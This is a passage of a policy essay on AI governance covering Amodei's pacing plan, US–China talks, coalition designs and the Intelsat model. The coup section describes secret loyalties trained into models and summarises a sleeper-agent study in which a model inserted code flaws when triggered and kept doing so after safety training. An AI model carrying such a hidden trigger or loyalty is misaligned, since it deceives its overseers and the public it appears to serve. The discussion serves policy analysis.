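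His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

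Amodei wrote that any slowdown by the democracies alone should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over Chinese ones, in a passage quoted in Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). If the democracies slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects might then lose control of their systems, or keep control and dominate the democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he again asked Washington to deny China chips and restrict distillation, and he urged AI companies to strengthen their security.

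This limit is tight. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and cut their speed by half while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The lead runs out after a year, and the Americans have gained six months for safety work. Slowing more gently would take longer but gain no more than six months. Yet Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". He could get that from the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic described in May, or from an agreement under which China slowed down too. Export controls therefore complement pacing, since they are meant to create the lead that pacing would use up.

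Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026) calls the essay a reversal, though it describes the steps Anthropic took alone as modest. "Reversal" fits Amodei's view of speed, since in 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense. It fits the entente less well, because the democracies still seek a lead and deny China chips. Pacing adds a stage in which they use that lead for safety, much as Aschenbrenner proposed in Situational Awareness. The main change is that governments could start negotiating with China immediately under the September plan, whereas in the 2024 version rivals came to terms after the coalition had outmatched them.

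Amodei (2026) kept this arrangement in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also proposes American laws to limit how fast AI can improve itself, which goes well beyond the pre-release testing he asked for in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, all three of which concern chips.

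Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he has since said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted such an agreement would last.

### Can anyone win?

Tegmark objects to the entente in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If the West pursues the entente, he expects China to race as well and both sides to neglect safety. He wants each country to stop its companies from building AI that they cannot control, and to concentrate on AI that works as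 a tool.

Amodei's best reply, in Part 2, is that the danger depends on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their models. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front encourage other companies to race.

The September essay also partly supports Tegmark, since Amodei presents the OpenAI incident as a warning to every developer, including Anthropic. Amodei's promise to stop is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his strategy. If Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would continue, and if every American company stopped, he expects China would pull ahead. A believable promise to stop would need the agreement with China that he considers difficult. But if Amodei is right that a year or two of careful work could greatly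 reduce the danger, Tegmark's conclusion that nobody can win doesn't follow.

### How the plan looks from Beijing

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state arms in response, and both may end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. Bauschard applies this idea to Amodei's plan and accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he warns that a large American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out, which would add to the risk of sabotage or a conflict over Taiwan.

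China's reaction to the September essay supports part of this argument. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called a private executive's proposal to slow down "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it, which is a fair description of the plan.

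Amodei could answer that China would seek advanced AI anyway, and that giving up the lead would leave democracies exposed without making Beijing more cooperative. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) doubt that China's rejection is permanent, and think its position may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that security dilemmas are milder when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Outside evaluators and better security at the labs threaten nobody. Military superiority, which Amodei named as the coalition's stick in 2024, is much harder to present as defensive. Amodei could ease the dilemma by telling China what limits the coalition would accept on its own use of AI, as Aschenbrenner proposes.

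### Authority beyond the coalition

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) welcomes Amodei's call for binding rules at home but argues that his international plan is too narrow. An engineered disease or an AI system that escapes control would harm people inside and outside the coalition. The coalition couldn't inspect developers in countries it excluded, and those countries would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan adds that developing countries with weak health systems and poor cyberdefences are among the most exposed, yet the June essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

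He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next big advance in AI, and he wants the most exposed states to help set testing standards. Arms-control experts would help design inspections that can work between rivals. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The best reply is that a universal body would have the same problem getting access, because its inspectors could enter a Chinese or American lab only if that government agreed. Ryan himself raises the failure of talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which he takes as a reason to start early. Those talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work.

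Ryan is right that work on standards and verification could start now. An authority that could restrict dangerous systems, which he also proposes, is much harder to achieve, and he doesn't explain why Washington or Beijing would submit to it. The September plan brings rivals into negotiations, but it gives no particular role to the poorer countries he is worried about.

### Does slowing down help China?

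Hawkish critics think Amodei concedes too much to safety. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the gap between them will close, and a small mistake about its size could let China move ahead.

The strongest reply is Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which argues that having about nine times China's computing power is a bigger advantage for America than a few months' lead in research. Leading American labs have about 3.5 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts, which he estimates could make their research about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' AI is equally capable. If so, they could slow down considerably and still match China's pace.

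The computing power they saved could run AI throughout the economy and the armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left, 17 times China's remaining half. Parrack also notes that rushing can itself cause delays, since failed training runs and forced pauses have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

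Amodei's argument depends on keeping the advantage in chips. He considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. Theft could also wipe out a research lead overnight, though he thinks a slower pace would give the labs time to improve their security. The hawks therefore have stronger arguments about chips and security, where Amodei agrees with them, than about pacing.

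### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China had begun to cooperate a little by the end of the year. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Days earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Amodei praised the new channel in Part 2.

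When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the meeting included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). It would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 commitment, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that one in writing.

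These talks are evidence against the idea that China will discuss safety only after it has fallen far behind. When they began, American models were not known to have the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wanted. The chip controls may still have helped persuade Beijing to talk, but no public evidence settles whether they did.

The talks are much weaker evidence of whether either side would keep an agreement to slow down. A hotline costs little and requires no inspections. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as still in its infancy. The hotline's first serious test will come when one country has an incident it would rather keep secret.

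## Would a single project or a single bloc hold too much power?

Critics who say these plans concentrate power warn of three dangers. A few people inside an American project could use its AI to seize the US government, the United States could dominate its allies, or the coalition could dominate every country outside it. These dangers need different safeguards. For example, Senate confirmation of the Project's leaders might protect Americans from a rogue director, but it would give allies such as Japan no say.

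### How a few people could seize the state

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs many soldiers and officials to follow orders, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit, because a president or a company chief could replace these people with AI systems that obey one person.

They add that someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public while acting for that person. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has only weaker ones.

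In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this hidden behaviour. A political loyalty would have to be subtler, since auditors would be looking for it.

Such a coup would be easier the more the army and civil service already relied on AI. Even a highly capable model in a data centre can't arrest legislators, although it might be able to disable the forces defending them. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against AI helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest models for several independent parties. That last measure would be hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's plan to confine the research team and its models to a secure site.

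### Why Aschenbrenner trusts the state more

Aschenbrenner agrees that superintelligence could make a coup possible, but he fears one led by a chief executive. In Situational Awareness, he compares private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks the labs' internal controls are so weak that an unvetted employee could also go rogue unnoticed.

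The US military has long had the means to seize power and hasn't used them. Aschenbrenner credits the constitution, the courts and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders, all of which have lasted for centuries. He also points out that nobody lets companies have nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check. The labs' special governance structures, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested", he writes. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

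This is a good argument against trusting company boards. But one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on is the refusal of generals, which Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to make irrelevant. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive's coup wouldn't need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with an automated army wouldn't need soldiers' cooperation either. Congress's control of money and the courts' power to issue orders would probably survive automation better, though courts would still need someone to enforce their rulings.

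### One project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs the case for merging the Western labs. A merger would end the race between Western companies, and pooling their chips might lengthen the American lead over China, leaving more time to pause. One project would also have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection.

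Each of these benefits is uncertain. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and competition also encourages them to scrutinise one another's models. China might respond by merging its own labs or trying harder to steal the model. A government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, however large its lead.

A merger would more clearly concentrate power. It would remove the rival companies that have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best models, so everyone else would probably get weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, since there is only one president. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", but it stresses its uncertainty.

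Having several companies is a weaker check on power if Aschenbrenner is right about the intelligence explosion, because the leading company could get so far ahead within months that the others could no longer expose or restrain it.

A single project could have internal checks. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, making its capabilities and risk assessments more transparent, and restricting its right to lobby or invest in the media. But a government could reverse these policies, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling useful products to survive.

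Another proposal is a board with binding authority over the project. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned as chief executive within days. A board would be harder to defy if it physically controlled something the project needed, such as part of the key that unlocks the model.

### Amodei's limits on governments and companies

Amodei distrusts both governments and companies with powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the technology's risks, including its use to seize power. According to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other autocracies, and then AI companies. Mowshowitz finds it curious that the companies come last.

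Amodei admits it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to call such companies a risk, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk*. He warns that they could use their products to "brainwash" users on a large scale. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said power had concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident".

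Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge. They could help defend a democracy, but The Decoder reports that he worries about too few "fingers on the button".

In his June essay on policy, Amodei turns these concerns into four proposals for American law. Courts, legislatures and senior officers would oversee autonomous weapons, and a judge or legal panel might hold an off switch. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons at home. It also could not get around privacy protections by buying people's data in bulk. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

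The rules on weapons address the gap in Aschenbrenner's defence. If machines replace the soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, there has to be another way to block such an order. Amodei suggests training the systems to respect legitimate oversight as one option, but a secret loyalty could defeat that training. A switch controlled by a judge is safer, provided the army can't disconnect it.

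He recommends regulation and stronger governance for companies, and cites the East India Company as a firm that took on state powers. His example of better governance is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. After what happened at OpenAI, it is hard to know how such a body would fare in a conflict with management.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

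If AI systems are to refuse some orders, someone has to decide which ones. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of his department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. The Pentagon had originally accepted a contract with Anthropic that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing private industry, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. that Friday. Amodei refused, and DW quoted him as arguing that such uses need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

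The act clearly lets the government buy a product that a company already sells ahead of other customers. Rozenshtein thinks it is less clear whether Hegseth could have demanded Claude without the contractual limits, though the law's broad wording arguably favours the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech. But threatening a company can work even without a court victory, and such pressure is one way the "voluntary" merger Aschenbrenner predicts could happen.

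The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars its products from Defense Department work. Rozenshtein pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the claim that the military needed Claude so badly that it had to compel access. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

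A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different rule. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block national-security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

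Aschenbrenner could point out that judges heard a company's complaint against the Pentagon and one ruled for the company. But the courts still hadn't settled the matter nine months after the ultimatum, and courts that slow would be little use during an intelligence explosion that takes a year.

The dispute also gives mixed evidence on whether several companies are safer than one. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was independent and had other customers. But other leading companies reportedly accepted the terms for at least unclassified work, so Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the military of AI. A refusal by staff inside a merged Project would matter more, but they would have less freedom to refuse.

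### Who gave company heads the right to decide?

Rozenshtein argues that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. A similar objection applies to Amodei's coalition. Nobody elected him to decide which countries deserve chips, and his company would profit from the decision. Shultz makes this complaint in the title of an essay about Amodei anointing himself Secretary of State.

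Amodei can reply that he publishes proposals and asks legislatures to act on them. That is a good defence of his essays, but not of his contract terms, which take effect without any vote. But if he dropped those terms, the Pentagon would decide alone until Congress passed a law.

### The United States and its allies

Aschenbrenner expects allies to restrain America's use of superintelligence, and some of them have leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats allies could make, such as withholding this equipment, selling it to China, or banning their citizens from working on American AI.

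These threats would work slowly. If ASML stopped its deliveries, America's existing data centres would keep running, but Washington could almost immediately cut off an ally's access to American companies' models by ordering the companies to do so. The allies' leverage is therefore greatest before the Project has built its clusters, and they would be wise to demand a vote then. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei offers them a formal veto, and even that may not last, as Britain found after the Quebec Agreement.

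### The coalition and everyone else

Amodei and Aschenbrenner would both let in countries outside the core alliance, but on the alliance's terms. Once the coalition had a decisive advantage, no outside power could hold it to the non-aggression promise in Aschenbrenner's offer. Excluded states can still build their own models, buy Chinese ones, steal American ones or sabotage the leader, but a decisive advantage would probably end these options too.

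Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

Amodei's best defence is that someone will lead, and that a bloc with civil-liberties conditions is better for most people than one led by the Chinese Communist Party. He also wants democracies to ban the worst abuses at home and use that precedent to create an international taboo against them. His case is persuasive if the only choice is between two dominant blocs, but it applies less to a world in which neither side gains a decisive advantage and outsiders can bargain with both.

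### The same charge against a universal body

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, makes the classic argument against world government in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Totalitarian states have had to compete with freer and richer countries, where their subjects can see a better life and sometimes find refuge. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee.

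Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put it at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These figures are guesses, but they show how much he values people having another country to go to.

Caplan's argument applies to an international body only if the body has enough power. A scientific panel doesn't take away anyone's refuge, and a regulator that bans certain training runs leaves national governments in place. A universal laboratory with the world's only superintelligence would be much closer to what Caplan fears, and so would a coalition that succeeded completely. Amodei hopes the entire world will eventually join his coalition, and Aschenbrenner wants a broad one "under a US-led umbrella".

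Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei relies on Caplan's argument. Aschenbrenner objects that states would break out of a treaty and that China would steal or exploit American research. Amodei objects that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI for repression and that agreements with them can go only as far as verification allows. Forethought adds that a UN-led project could stall in the Security Council and would have to make more concessions to authoritarian countries. But it also thinks such a project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China.

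### Intelsat, a design in between

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, included countries besides the United States, but its members did not have equal control. The United States could have built the network alone in 1964. It chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because other countries would have to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them.

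Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each member used the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), this gave the United States 60.1% of the vote at first, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% beyond the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

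The first agreement also required the members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. The Soviet Union had launched a rival system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. A rival superintelligence project might be more dangerous than a rival satellite network was.

In its 2026 proposal, Forethought adapts this model to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block a major decision.

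The proposal backs these votes with physical controls. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. This is much stronger than a board that can only issue orders. But a model has to be unlocked to run, so the encryption would do little to stop a government seizing a data centre where the model was already running.

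Outsiders would get less than members. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share in 10% of the equity, with half split equally between countries and half by population. Nigeria would get roughly 0.2% of the equity, while a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. Countries that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

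China could join, though not as a founder, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join. China would still have to accept an American majority and stop its own frontier training. It might agree if it were sure it would lose the race, which is also when Aschenbrenner would make his offer.

The draft treaty is temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States still needed its partners' ground stations when it gave up its majority in Intelsat, and it might need its partners much less after AGI. Allies who want a larger share later would be safer writing it into the first treaty.
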